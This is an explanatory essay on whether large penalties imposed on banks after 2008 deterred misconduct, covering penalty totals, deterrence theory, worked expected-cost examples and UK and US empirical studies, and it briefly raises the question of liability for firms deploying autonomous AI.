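# Whether Large After-the-Fact Penalties Changed Bank Behavior, and What Follows for Deployers of Autonomous AI

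## The penalties banks paid after 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–08 began in the American mortgage market and led governments in the United States and Europe to rescue banks. Over the following decade, regulators and prosecutors, most of them American, made large banks pay hundreds of billions of dollars for misconduct, much of it from before the crisis. It is harder to determine whether these penalties changed how banks behave than to add them up, since a bank can pay a very large sum and carry on as before.

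Lawyers and economists call this kind of control *ex post liability*, meaning that a firm must pay or is otherwise punished after harm or a breach has occurred. *Ex ante regulation* means rules, approvals and inspections that apply before harm occurs. Banks are subject to both. A bank needs a license and a minimum amount of capital whatever its record, and it also has to pay if it cheats its customers.

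The choice between them matters for firms that deploy autonomous AI (systems that act toward a goal without a person approving each action), because a legislature could let such firms deploy freely and make them pay for any harm afterwards. That protects people only if the prospect of paying changes how a large firm acts beforehand. Banks after 2008 are one of the biggest cases for checking whether it does.

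### What the totals count

The most quoted figure comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Its *Global Risk 2017* (2017) put cumulative penalties since the crisis at roughly $321 billion through the end of 2016. The Chinese edition of the full report, *监管改革浪潮不减，金融机构破浪前行* (Grasshoff, Mogul and colleagues, 2017), counted only the 50 largest European and US banks and left out penalties below a threshold of $50 million, later $20 million. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* gives BCG's split as 56% to US regulators, 6% to European regulators and 38%, or about $123 billion, to customer relief, which is not a fine. *Banks Have Paid $321 Billion in Fines Since the Financial Crisis* (Toh, 2017) was therefore too broad in describing the total as fines paid by banks across the world.

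Grasshoff and colleagues report that yearly penalties rose from $8 billion in 2010 to $52 billion in 2012 and $77 billion in 2014, then fell to $25 billion in 2015 before rising to $42 billion in 2016. By comparison, US bank regulators levied around $50 million a year in fines in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to GlobalCapital. BCG's *Global Risk 2018* (2018) puts the cumulative total at $345 billion by the end of 2017, with the pace slowing.

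The figure usually cited for the United States alone is $139 billion between January 2012 and December 2014. It comes from *Does Finance Benefit Society?* (Zingales 2015), which lists all the settlements included. The list is labeled "fines", but it also includes consumer relief and payments to private companies, such as $1.7 billion from Bank of America to the bond insurer MBIA. It has two errors. It records a Wells Fargo settlement as $6.5 billion, when the real amount was a little over $6.5 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *SEC penalizes Wells Fargo for not disclosing investment risks*. It also counts Citigroup's $4 billion penalty for selling bad mortgage securities twice, once on its own and once within a $7 billion settlement. Correcting both errors lowers the total to about $128 billion, so the original figure is reliable as an order of magnitude but not as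 an exact amount.

Customer remediation, conduct failings and fines cost five UK-based banks (RBS, Lloyds, HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered) £38.7 billion in 2011–14, over 60% of their profits, according to *UK bank profits up 62%*, a press release from the accounting firm KPMG. The BBC reported the figure in *Banks 'pay 60%' of profits in fines and customer payments*. A year later, KPMG's *The search for growth* (2016) put remediation at £55 billion for 2011–15, or 72% of profits.

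Other totals for roughly the same years are much larger or much smaller, mostly because they count different things. DW's *Financial crisis bank fines hit record sum* compared BCG's $321 billion with a *Financial Times* count of $150 billion, and explained that BCG's figure also covers money laundering, benchmark rigging and sanctions violations. Bayes Business School's *Centre for Banking Research launches Conduct Costs Project* reported a total of more than £377 billion for just 20 banks between 2008 and 2018, including private lawsuits and the cost of buying back securities at full price. The project's researchers explained in The Conversation's *Banks pay a heavy price for the crisis* (2014) that it exists because no regulator was keeping a log of these payments.

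### What the banks had done

Four kinds of misconduct account for most of the money.

- **Mortgage securities.** Banks packaged home loans into bonds and sold them to investors while misdescribing how risky the loans were; Bank of America's $16.65 billion settlement in 2014 is the largest by a single bank in Zingales's list.
- **Benchmark rigging.** Traders got their banks to submit false figures for Libor, a reference interest rate that set the payments on loans and derivatives around the world, and UBS paid $1.5 billion for it.
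- **Money-laundering failures.** Banks moved money without checking whose it was, or moved it for countries under US sanctions, as BNP Paribas did at a cost of $8.9 billion.
- **Mis-selling.** Banks sold customers products that they did not want or understand, above all payment protection insurance in the UK, which was meant to cover missed loan repayments.

The mix of misconduct behind the penalties differs by country. In the US, mortgage-related cases make up $113 billion of Zingales's $139 billion, and still about four-fifths of the corrected total. In the UK, KPMG attributed almost half of the 2014 bill to the mis-selling of payment protection insurance and interest-rate hedging products.

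Most of these payments also came long after the conduct. Wells Fargo made the improper sales in 2007 and settled in 2012. BCG noted that most penalties in 2017 were for conduct from years earlier. The peak in the totals in 2013 and 2014 therefore reflects when banks settled, and is very weak evidence of how they behaved in those years.

### The forms a penalty takes

Regulators call any formal measure against a bank an enforcement action. People often call all of them "fines", which is a problem here because the measures fall on different people and could plausibly have different effects.

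A *fine* is money that a bank pays to the state as punishment, and *redress* is money that it pays to the customers it harmed. Redress can be the larger part. Bayes Business School put regulator-directed redress at nearly 60% of its £377 billion total. Some American settlements include money that fits neither definition well. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department, Federal and State Partners Secure Record $7 Billion Global Settlement* (2014) announced that Citigroup would pay $7 billion for misleading investors about its mortgage securities. Breslow's *Citigroup to Pay $7 Billion to End Mortgage Deal Probe* (2014) reported that this included a $4 billion cash penalty and $2.5 billion in relief for struggling homeowners. The homeowner relief cost the bank something but did not compensate the investors it had misled.

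A *deferred prosecution agreement* is a settlement in which prosecutors suspend criminal charges while the firm pays and meets conditions, such as rebuilding its compliance department. In a *non-prosecution agreement*, they don't file charges at all. Both spare the firm a conviction, and American prosecutors came to rely on them. The *Texas Law Review* article *Corporate Crime and Punishment* counts 101 such agreements in 2015, the peak, up from about a tenth as many ten years earlier. Trials are rare by comparison, and only twelve corporations were convicted at trial between 2006 and 2019.

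A *supervisory order* tells a bank to change its practices or limits what business it may do. GlobalCapital traces how US regulators acquired these powers. Under the banking law of 1933, they could punish disobedience only by ending a bank's deposit insurance, which would probably have caused a run and destroyed the bank, so the sanction was of little use for improving conduct. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and money penalties in 1978. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators could also demand new management, set capital requirements, halt dividends and cap growth. Such an order falls between the two types of control because a breach triggers it, as with liability, but it then restricts the bank in advance, as regulation does.

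Finally, the authorities can impose a *sanction on an individual*: a personal fine, a ban from the industry or a criminal charge. This was the least common outcome in the United States. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* reports the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's finding that only 34% of the deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 were accompanied by the prosecution of any individual, usually a junior one. Of the 414 people charged, 30.9% went to prison. In early 2015, Zingales wrote that he knew of no financial executive in jail for the mortgage frauds and that shareholders had paid instead. By contrast, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has made named bank managers answerable for their own areas since March 2016.

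### Two kinds of deterrence

*Specific deterrence* is a penalty's effect on the later conduct of the firm or person penalized, and *general deterrence* is its effect on others who see it. It would be specific deterrence if BNP Paribas stopped handling forbidden payments after 2014 because of what it had paid, and general deterrence if a competitor with a clean record read about the $8.9 billion penalty and hired more compliance staff.

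A penalty can affect the fined bank and its competitors differently. The fined bank may conclude that the worst is over and that it can afford another fine, while the penalty scares its competitors. Or the fined bank may reform under close supervision while the others decide that it was unlucky. In theory, both effects depend on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught, so a huge fine that banks regard as a freak event may deter them less than its size suggests.

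Zingales prefers rules that shape incentives from the start to after-the-fact punishment, because he thinks lobbying can block enforcement more easily than it can undo a rule. His argument is about politics, so it could be right even if every fine that regulators manage to impose deters very well.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Most misconduct stays hidden. Ashton, Burnett and colleagues (2018), in *Has the financial regulatory environment improved in the UK?*, call this partial observability and point out that it makes the number of detected cases hard to interpret. A rise could mean that the regulator has become better at finding misconduct, or that banks have become less afraid of committing it.

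Suppose, for example, that banks commit 100 breaches a year and the regulator finds 10% of them, which gives 10 cases. The regulator then doubles its detection rate to 20%, and the banks notice and cut their breaches to 70. There are now 14 cases, so the official count has risen by 40% even though misconduct has fallen by 30%.

Nobody knows what share of bank misconduct is detected. Zingales cites an estimate, from his own work with Alexander Dyck and Adair Morse, that only a quarter of frauds at large US companies come to light. They studied companies that had to find new auditors when the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. The new auditors presumably examined the books closely, so the fraud revealed at these companies gives some indication of how much normally goes undetected elsewhere. Ashton and colleagues cite an estimate that regulators caught perhaps 13% to 17% of price-fixing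 cartels in Europe in any given year. Neither estimate is specific to bank misconduct, but both suggest that regulators see a minority of what happens.

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* criticizes the US government for publishing detailed figures on robbery but none on corporate crime. It therefore relies on indirect measures of misconduct: reports of suspicious activity that banks file about themselves, consumer complaints, and whistleblower tips. Each of these can rise for reasons unrelated to conduct. For instance, tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission might increase because more employees have heard about the large rewards.

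The other difficulty is that penalized banks are not a random sample. Regulators pick them for their conduct, for their size, or because someone reported them. Some of the worst offenders are missing from the sample. New Century Financial, a major mortgage lender, went bankrupt, and Zingales notes that such firms escaped charges. Even among the banks that were penalized, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead in either direction. A bank fined after an exceptionally bad period will probably look better a few years later even if the fine did nothing, because such periods end. But examiners are now going through the bank's files and will find problems they would have missed before, which makes it look worse.

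Researchers' standard response is a method called *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Take a made-up case in which the measure is customer complaints per 10,000 accounts:

| | Before the fines | After the fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fined banks | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Other banks | 30 | 25 | −5 |

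Complaints fell by 12 at the fined banks and by 5 at banks that paid nothing. The drop of 5 happened without fines, perhaps because the economy improved or a new law came in, and the fined banks would presumably have had it anyway. The estimated effect of the fines is therefore −12 − (−5) = −7.

The method assumes that without the fines both groups would have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. No one can observe whether it holds. A researcher can check whether the groups followed similar trends in the years before the fines, which is useful evidence but isn't proof, particularly if regulators chose their targets because those banks were at their worst.

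General deterrence can also distort this comparison. Suppose 3 of the 5 points by which complaints fell at the other banks came from watching their competitors pay. Only 2 points of the decline would then have happened without the fines, so the effect on the fined banks was −10, and subtracting all 5 points removes part of that effect. A study that compares fined banks with their peers can therefore understate what fines do, and the understatement grows when the fines frighten those peers more.

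One way around this is to draw the comparison group from a place where the fines don't apply. Ashton and colleagues compared the UK with Australia, which has a similar legal tradition and kept the same structure of financial regulation throughout their study period, 2002 to 2016. Australian firms had less reason to react to British penalties than other British firms did. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from the effects of other changes that happened in the UK and not in Australia, such as the breakup of the main British regulator in 2013.

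## How a penalty is supposed to change a decision

The standard theory of deterrence comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offense when it benefits them more than any other use of their time and resources would. On this assumption, offenders differ from everyone else in the costs and benefits they face, and the theory doesn't need to give them a special psychology. Authorities can then reduce offending by catching more people or punishing them more heavily.

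For a bank, this means comparing what a breach earns with what the bank can expect to pay for it. A £10m penalty that the bank has a 20% chance of paying costs it £2m on average. Penalties also tend to arrive years after the conduct, and a payment due later costs less today because the bank can invest the money in the meantime. A penalty therefore deters a breach when

gain < detection probability × penalty ÷ (1 + discount rate)ⁿ

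where *n* is the number of years between the breach and the penalty. The penalty includes everything the bank loses if regulators catch it: the fine, redress, legal costs and lost business. The detection probability is the bank's own estimate, since a bank can't respond to a risk it doesn't know about.

### A worked example

Suppose a sales practice earns a bank £100m. The regulator has a 20% chance of catching it, the penalty would come six years later, and the bank discounts future money at 8% a year.

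A bank can expect to profit from a practice that gains it £100m even if the fine is £300m. If the fine is due in six years, it costs the bank about £189m in today's money. If the bank expects to pay one time in five, the expected present cost falls to about £38m, and the practice is worth £62m to the bank. The fine would have to reach about £793m before the bank broke even.

Doubling the detection probability to 40% halves the break-even fine to £397m. It also doubles the expected cost of the £300m fine to £76m, which is still too low to deter. That fine starts to deter only if the regulator also works faster.

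| Detection probability | Delay | Break-even fine | Expected present cost of a £300m fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 years | £793m | £38m |
| 40% | 6 years | £397m | £76m |
| 20% | 2 years | £583m | £51m |
| 40% | 2 years | £292m | £103m |

The 20% chance of getting caught is an assumption, set between the estimates for cartels and for corporate fraud. Banks also have to guess their chance of getting caught, and a bank that puts it at 5% may not be deterred by a fine that would deter it at 20%.

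### Removing the gain or reflecting the harm

The £793m fine cancels the bank's expected gain from the practice. Regulators sometimes aim lower and make a firm hand back what it earned. In the example, a bank that risks losing only its £100m profit faces an expected present cost of £12.6m, so it still expects to profit by going ahead.

Economists often start from the harm instead. In Becker's analysis, if the authorities catch every offender at no cost, the best fine equals the harm to the rest of society. If catching offenders costs something, the offenders should pay for that too. When many offenders escape, the fine on those caught has to be larger. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) therefore set a firm's liability at the harm divided by the probability of detection.

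Say the practice costs customers £250m. With the same delay and detection probability as before, the harm-based fine is about £1.98bn. That would deter the bank even if the true detection probability were only a little above 8%.

Now suppose the practice breaks a rule but does only £40m of harm. The harm-based fine is £317m, which the bank expects to cost it £40m in today's money, so it goes ahead. In Becker's terms that is the right outcome, because the gain exceeds the harm. A regulator who thinks banks should obey the rule regardless would want the £793m fine. The two approaches rarely conflict over mis-selling, because most of what the bank gains is money its customers lose.

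A harm-based fine also requires someone to put a price on the harm, which is fairly easy when a customer was overcharged but much harder when someone died. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* gives death as an example of a cost that courts may be unable to calculate.

### The executive's calculation

In practice, a person makes the decision on the bank's behalf. Suppose the executive who approves the practice receives a £1m bonus for it and owns 0.1% of the bank's shares.

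As a shareholder, the executive gains £100,000 from the £100m profit and loses about £38,000 from the expected cost of a £300m fine, which doesn't affect the bonus. Raising the fine to £793m wipes out the bank's expected profit, but the executive is still £1m ahead, because the loss on the shares cancels only the gain on the shares and the bonus remains. To deter the executive through the shares alone, the fine would have to be about £8.7bn, eleven times the bank's break-even figure. Even a fine that large would not affect an executive who sells the shares within six years.

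This leaves out the chance that the executive loses their job or reputation, and it assumes that the bank can't recover the bonus through a clawback. Still, the gap is too large for moderate changes to the numbers to close.

Law professors Arlen and Kraakman build their argument on this difference between a firm and the people in it. If employees share the firm's interests or do as they are told, making the firm pay is enough. If their interests differ and the firm can't control them for free, the state can't stop misconduct just by raising the firm's liability until misconduct is unprofitable. They add that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but don't directly bear the company's liability for it. They expect managers to care a good deal about profits, so they don't consider fines on companies useless, but they think this gap makes such fines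 less effective and may call for separate incentives aimed at individuals.

Shareholders could in theory close the gap by insisting on better controls. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* argues that they are unlikely to, because a company's share price usually falls when prosecutors file charges, recovers quickly, and then tends to rise when they announce the fine. Coffee (2022) also finds that even record corporate fines seldom move the share price. The reaction to the fine is weak evidence, because investors may have expected it or something worse. The quick recovery after the charges is stronger evidence, because it suggests that investors never expected the penalty to matter much.

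### Making firms find and report wrongdoers

A personal fine on the executive alone would have to be about £7.9m to cancel out the £1m bonus, assuming the same detection probability and delay, and many executives couldn't pay that much. Prison is another way to punish the executive, but it is expensive for the state, and prosecutors first have to work out who was responsible.

The firm is often better placed to do that, so Arlen and Kraakman treat its liability as a way to get it to act against employees who commit misconduct. A firm can discipline employees more cheaply than a court can. It can make misconduct harder or less rewarding, for example by adding financial controls or changing how it pays people. It can also monitor staff, investigate suspicions and report what it finds. Liability makes the threat to do these things believable, because employees know the firm will otherwise have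 to pay.

A firm can hurt itself by looking for its own misconduct. In the earlier example, if the bank's auditors discover the practice soon after it makes its profit, reporting it and paying the full fine at once costs £793m, whereas keeping quiet has an expected present cost of £100m. Reporting makes financial sense only if it cuts the fine by at least about 87%. A bank that foresees this may prefer auditors who are less likely to find misconduct.

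Arlen and Kraakman therefore reject simple *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for every wrong its employees commit at work, whatever it did to stop them. They also reject letting firms off entirely if they had a compliance program, because a firm that doesn't pay for the harm it causes will do too much of the activity that causes it. In most cases they favor a mixture: penalties start high and fall for firms that monitor, investigate and report, but even a firm that did everything right owes the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the firm's own monitoring and reporting raise that probability from 20% to 80%, the amount it owes falls by three-quarters.

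American sentencing guidelines have offered reductions of this kind since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman thought them badly designed. Coffee concluded 25 years later that companies rarely report themselves despite the legal incentives, and that courts give generous credit for compliance programs that failed. In more recent work, Arlen and Kornhauser still regard self-reporting as essential because officials rarely detect corporate misconduct on their own. They oppose a full defense for companies with compliance programs because a program shows too little about how a company really treats its staff. For example, a bank can run excellent training and still promote the salespeople who ignore it.

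### What limits the size of a fine

A regulator could in theory make up for poor detection with enormous fines. Becker showed that this policy would use the fewest resources if offenders were indifferent to risk, because catching people takes resources while a fine only transfers money. With a 1% chance of detection, the break-even fine in the example is about £15.9bn.

Fines usually can't rise that far, partly because the offender may not have the money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when potential liability exceeds a firm's assets. Someone with $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 the same as liability of $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. An electric utility with assets of $100m might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

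In Shavell's model, the firm chooses how much to spend on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident. In a simplified version, an accident would do £1bn of harm, and safeguards costing £20m would cut its probability from 10% to 5%. The safeguards are worth buying because they prevent £50m of expected harm. But for a firm with assets of £250m, they reduce expected liability by only 5% of £250m, or £12.5m, so it doesn't buy them.

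The result can change under a *negligence* rule, which makes a firm liable only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the safeguards, the same firm can spend £20m on them and owe nothing, or skip them and face a 10% chance of losing £250m. Skipping them costs £25m on average, so the firm buys them. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule produces proper care at lower levels of assets than strict liability does, although firms with too little to lose will ignore both rules.

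The usual remedies are rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as a legal requirement that firms hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) points out that such requirements can also shut out small firms whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken it if they can't.

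A regulator can also order the safeguards directly. This works even on a firm with few assets, provided the regulator can check compliance and enforce the order, but the regulator has to know which safeguards are worth their cost. Liability leaves that judgment to the firm, which usually knows its own business better. The case for ex post liability is therefore strongest where firms know more than regulators, can pay for the harm they do and are likely to get caught. Regulation works better where harm could exceed a firm's assets or would often go undetected.

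A large bank can easily pay a £300m fine. The judgment-proof problem arises for banks mainly with losses on the scale of 2008, and with smaller lenders that fail, as New Century did.

Statutes also limit fines, and *Corporate Crime and Punishment* notes that the ideal fine may be well above the legal maximum. If the law capped the fine in the example at £300m, the regulator would need a detection probability of at least 53% to deter the bank.

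Finally, the authorities may fear that a penalty will harm others. Becker treated fines as almost costless to society because someone receives whatever the offender pays. But if a penalty brings down a large bank, depositors, borrowers and other banks suffer losses from which nobody gains. Critics call the resulting leniency "too big to jail". *Corporate Crime and Punishment* argues that concern for shareholders and the wider economy may shield the most damaging misconduct from adequate punishment. It also quotes Rod Rosenstein, then the US Deputy Attorney General, who said in 2018 that corporate prosecutions should avoid penalties that "disproportionately punish innocent employees, shareholders, customers and other stakeholders".

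Rosenstein's worry is reasonable, but a bank that expects prosecutors to hold back because of it will treat the largest penalty they would dare to impose as its maximum loss, much as Shavell's firm treats the value of its assets. The worry is also a much weaker reason not to prosecute individuals, because a large bank can survive the conviction of an executive.

### Certainty against severity

If fines can't rise far enough, deterrence has to depend more on detection. Research on ordinary crime suggests that detection is more effective than severity anyway. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economic literature and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reports that studies of police presence consistently find a deterrent effect, while lengthening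 prison sentences that are already long has a modest effect at most. In a separate chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin states the principle more narrowly, as the certainty of apprehension being what deters. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

This may not carry over to banks. In Becker's model, a given percentage increase in the probability of detection deters more than the same percentage increase in the fine only if offenders like risk. If they are indifferent to risk, the two work equally well, and if they dislike it, the larger fine works better. A burglar may well like risk, but a large bank whose shareholders also own many other companies is probably closer to indifferent, and it employs people who can calculate the expected penalty.

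But the people inside the bank may not calculate at all. Arlen and Kornhauser cite psychological research in which people make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, lean toward their own interest, and find ways to keep thinking of themselves as ethical. They feel less guilt when they share a decision with others, as people in banks often do. A huge penalty that their employer might face in six years would presumably have little influence on such a decision, whereas an inspector who visits every quarter might have more.

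The direct evidence on companies is weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of corporate offenses, including environmental, financial and labor violations. For punishment of companies, ten results from studies that compared firms at one point in time gave an average correlation of 0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18), where positive numbers mean deterrence. Two results from studies that followed companies over time gave an average of −0.053. Neither average was statistically significant, and the figures are compatible with a modest deterrent effect or with none. Across all the types of intervention examined, only 4 of 25 average effects were statistically significant. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, so some of the apparent effect may come from poor methods.

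Simpson and colleagues didn't compare certainty with severity directly. Their closest measure of certainty was a category called regulatory policy, which includes inspections. In that category, eight results that compared groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect, but eighteen correlations showed none. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) later analyzed 80 results from 58 studies and again found that regulatory policy had an inconsistent effect at the company level. Only combinations of several measures deterred consistently.

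Inspections may have had so little effect in some studies because they were too rare. Van Rooij and Fine, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, suggest that detection may have to pass some threshold before it deters anyone. They also cite research showing that companies often don't know how likely or severe punishment is, that they can easily hide violations, and that more enforcement can lead to more evasion. The claim that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity is therefore well supported for street crime and plausible for banks, but nobody has established it for corporations.

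### The conditions for deterrence

Detection, size and speed multiply together in the formula, so a regulator can make up for weakness in one with strength in another until the fine reaches one of its limits. None of them can make up for a rule that nobody could have understood in advance, and only an implausibly large fine would make up for a penalty that misses the person who decides. For a penalty to change a decision, then, the theory requires the following:

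- **Detection:** The bank expects regulators to find a good share of breaches, or expects its own staff to find and report them.
- **Size:** The penalty exceeds the gain even after the bank allows for the chance of escape. The bank is able to pay it, and the authorities are willing to impose it.
- **Speed:** The penalty arrives before discounting shrinks it too much, and while the people responsible still have something to lose.
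- **Reach:** Enough of the cost falls on those who make the decision, either directly or because the bank passes it on to them.
- **A knowable standard:** The bank can tell beforehand what counts as a breach. The negligence rule in the safeguards example works only because the firm knows that spending £20m will protect it. A firm that can't tell what a court will require may spend far too much, or it may decide that the court will blame it whatever it does and spend nothing.

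## Whether misconduct fell across the industry

Two studies of whether misconduct fell across a whole financial sector after the crisis reached opposite conclusions. In Britain, Ashton and colleagues found that regulators caught fewer offenders after 2010, and concluded that deterrence had improved. In the United States, the law professors Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin found in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that reports of misconduct and repeat offenses were both rising, and concluded that fines were probably too small or too rare to deter.

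Both studies infer misconduct from what regulators, banks, employees or customers recorded, because neither had a direct measure of it. These inferences are unreliable, and the two studies cover very different firms.

### What a fall in cases can mean

Ashton and colleagues collected 1,869 Final Notices, the documents in which British financial regulators announce penalties, and, for comparison, 412 enforceable undertakings, which are promises that firms negotiate with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). After they removed cases that didn't fit, such as businesses operating without a license, the notices covered 1,389 British firms and the undertakings covered 266 Australian firms. They counted a firm as an offender in any year in which the regulator acted against it or one of its employees.

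Their reasoning starts from an identity:

n = (1 − ω)ρN

Here *N* is the number of regulated firms, ω (omega) is the share of them deterred from offending, ρ (rho) is the chance that the regulator catches an offender, and *n* is the number of offenders it catches. Only *N* and *n* can be looked up.

The study's own counts show why this matters. The British regulator caught 202 of 57,058 firms in 2010 and 110 of 58,918 in 2011. Suppose it caught 10% of offenders in 2010, so that 2,020 firms were offending and 96.5% were deterred. What happened in 2011 depends on the detection rate that year:

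| Detection rate in 2011 | Offending firms in 2011 | Share of firms deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,200 | 96.3% |
| 10% | 1,100 | 98.1% |
| 25% | 440 | 99.3% |

Cases fell by almost half in all three rows. But if the regulator had become half as likely to catch offenders, slightly more firms were offending than before. A drop in cases is good news only if detection held steady or improved, so the argument depends on estimating ρ.

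### Estimating what the regulator misses

Ashton and colleagues borrowed *capture-recapture*, a method from ecology. A biologist using it might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If she catches 50 fish a week later and 10 of them have marks, she has caught 10% of the marked fish. She has presumably caught about 10% of all the fish too, so the lake holds about 500.

A penalty counts as a capture, and a later penalty for the same firm counts as a recapture. Because the set of firms changes over time, the method estimates a survival rate φ (phi) alongside ρ. φ is the probability that a firm is still catchable a year later. A firm stops being catchable if it closes, gives up misconduct for good, or hides it so well that regulators never catch it again.

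The bank Abbey National, for example, received penalties in 2012 and 2014 but not in 2013 or 2015, so its record for those four years is 1, 0, 1, 0. Given the penalty in 2012, the probability of the rest of that record is

φ(1 − ρ) × φρ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ρ)]

The bank survived to 2013 and escaped detection, then survived to 2014 and was caught. The bracket covers 2015, when the bank had either stopped being catchable or escaped again. If φ were 0.8 and ρ were 0.2, the probability of this record would be 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 8.6%. Software tries different values of φ and ρ until it finds the ones that make the combined records of all the firms most likely.

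The estimated detection rates are upper bounds, because they describe firms that regulators have caught at least once, and firms that never get caught are presumably harder to catch. The researchers care more about whether the rate changed than about its level, so the bias is a serious problem only if its size changed too.

### The British estimates

Statistical tests on the British data put the turning point in the last quarter of 2010. An average of 166 offending firms were caught per year from 2006 to 2010, and 116 per year from 2011 to 2016. Ashton and colleagues found a significant fall relative to Australia in all four versions of their analysis. They found no significant change in detection, and concluded from both results that deterrence had risen.

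The finding on detection is too imprecise to rule out a fall in detection large enough to explain the whole drop in cases, even after allowing for the rise in Australian cases over the same years. The estimated change in log odds was −0.54, with a standard error of 0.82, which means that the odds of detection fell by an estimated 42% relative to Australia. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 88% to a near tripling. It is this wide because the method estimates detection from firms that offended in more than one year, and only about 100 British firms and 21 Australian ones did.

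*Known unknowns* (Ashton, Burnett and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, used only British data, dropping Australia, and reached a different conclusion about detection. It estimated the yearly chance that the regulator would catch an offender again once more than a year had passed since the last penalty. That chance rose from about 10% before 2011 (95% confidence interval 6% to 15%) to 25% afterwards (16% to 38%). The increase came from mis-selling and fraud cases, with no clear change for failures to report or comply. The overall rise was similar when individuals were excluded, from 11% to 23%.

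If detection rose while cases fell, deterrence improved by more than the case count suggests. This argument has a different problem from the one in the 2018 paper, but it is stronger because it doesn't treat an imprecise estimate as zero.

A marked fish is always in the lake to be caught, but a penalized firm can be caught again only if it offends again. The recapture rate therefore depends on both how often penalized firms reoffend and how often regulators catch them when they do. If 20% of penalized firms reoffend in a given year and the regulator catches half of those, the recapture rate is 10%. If 50% reoffend and the regulator still catches half, the rate rises to 25%. The survival rate allows for firms that give up misconduct permanently, but not for firms that start offending more often.

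Regulators may also have begun to watch firms that had already been caught more closely. Recaptures would then rise even if firms with a clean record were as likely as before to get away with misconduct.

### Whether fines caused the fall

Suppose deterrence did improve. The data still give little reason to credit fines on large banks.

Most of the 57,000 firms were brokers, financial advisers and other businesses much smaller than banks. About 56% of the cases involved reporting or compliance failures, including failure to pay the regulator's fees. The regulator canceled the offender's permission to do business in 52% of cases and imposed a fine in 27%. Losing that permission puts a small broker out of business, which is a very different threat from a fine that a large bank pays out of profits.

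Excluding paperwork offenses also changes the results. For the remaining offenses combined, Ashton and colleagues estimated that detection improved but found no clear fall in the share of firms caught. Mis-selling alone fits their explanation best. Cases fell, and in a simpler version of the model, estimated detection rose from about 1% to 15%, though the range around the later figure is wide, from 6% to 33%.

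The timing also makes it harder to credit large fines with the fall in cases. The average fine was £1.05m in 2010 and £1.17m in 2011, so fines had barely risen when cases began to fall. The average then jumped to £5.4m in 2012 and £33.5m in 2014. Firms may have expected tougher penalties, but the example of large fines can't have deterred anyone in 2011, because regulators had not yet imposed many.

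Ashton and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the number of fines in one year and the number of offenders in the next, though they had expected more fines to lead to fewer offenders. In the 2018 version, more cases with fines were followed by more offenders a year later, perhaps because both rise when a regulator is busy. Neither result supports the idea that fines deter misconduct, but they don't rule it out, because the number of fines doesn't measure their size.

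Other things were changing in Britain besides the structure of regulation. The researchers mention more media coverage of financial misconduct and a possible change in banking culture, but they don't try to separate the effects of these from the effect of punishment. The regulators also spent more on running costs, which rose from £305m in 2008 to £528m in 2013, and this would presumably help them catch offenders regardless of the size of the fines.

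The size of the fall depends on the years compared. Before the break, the average number of firms caught per year is 166 if the count starts in 2006, 132 if it starts in 2004, and 109 if it starts in 2002, when the regulator was new. After the break, the number dropped to 82 in 2015 and doubled to 164 in 2016, close to the average for 2006 to 2010. The share of firms caught fell faster than the number partly because the total number of firms rose from 66,870 in 2013 to 84,596 in 2014, the year the regulator took over consumer credit.

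### Australia as a comparison

The 2018 study's comparison with Australia leaves out the years before 2006 because the two countries' trends were clearly not parallel then. ASIC caught an average of 10 firms a year from 2006 to 2010 and about 20 a year from 2011 to 2016. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the Australian increase from the British change, which makes the fall in Britain look larger.

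The adjustment is fair if the Australian count rose because misconduct was growing everywhere, since Britain then did well to see a fall. If the count rose only because ASIC became more active, the adjustment overstates the effect of the British reforms.

A public inquiry later gave good reason to distrust the Australian count. In December 2017 the government appointed Kenneth Hayne, a former judge, to lead a Royal Commission into misconduct in banking and related industries. Monash Lens' *The problem with Australia's banks is one of too much law* (2018) said Hayne's interim report strongly criticized the regulators for lacking determination to detect misbehavior and enforce the law. According to The Conversation, the interim report found that ASIC rarely went to court and often settled for an apology, a small penalty notice or an enforceable undertaking in which the company conceded only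 that ASIC had reasonable "concerns".

Ashton and colleagues counted those undertakings. The count measures how often ASIC chose to negotiate and reached an agreement, which may have little to do with how much misconduct there was. None of the undertakings between 2005 and 2009 included a fine.

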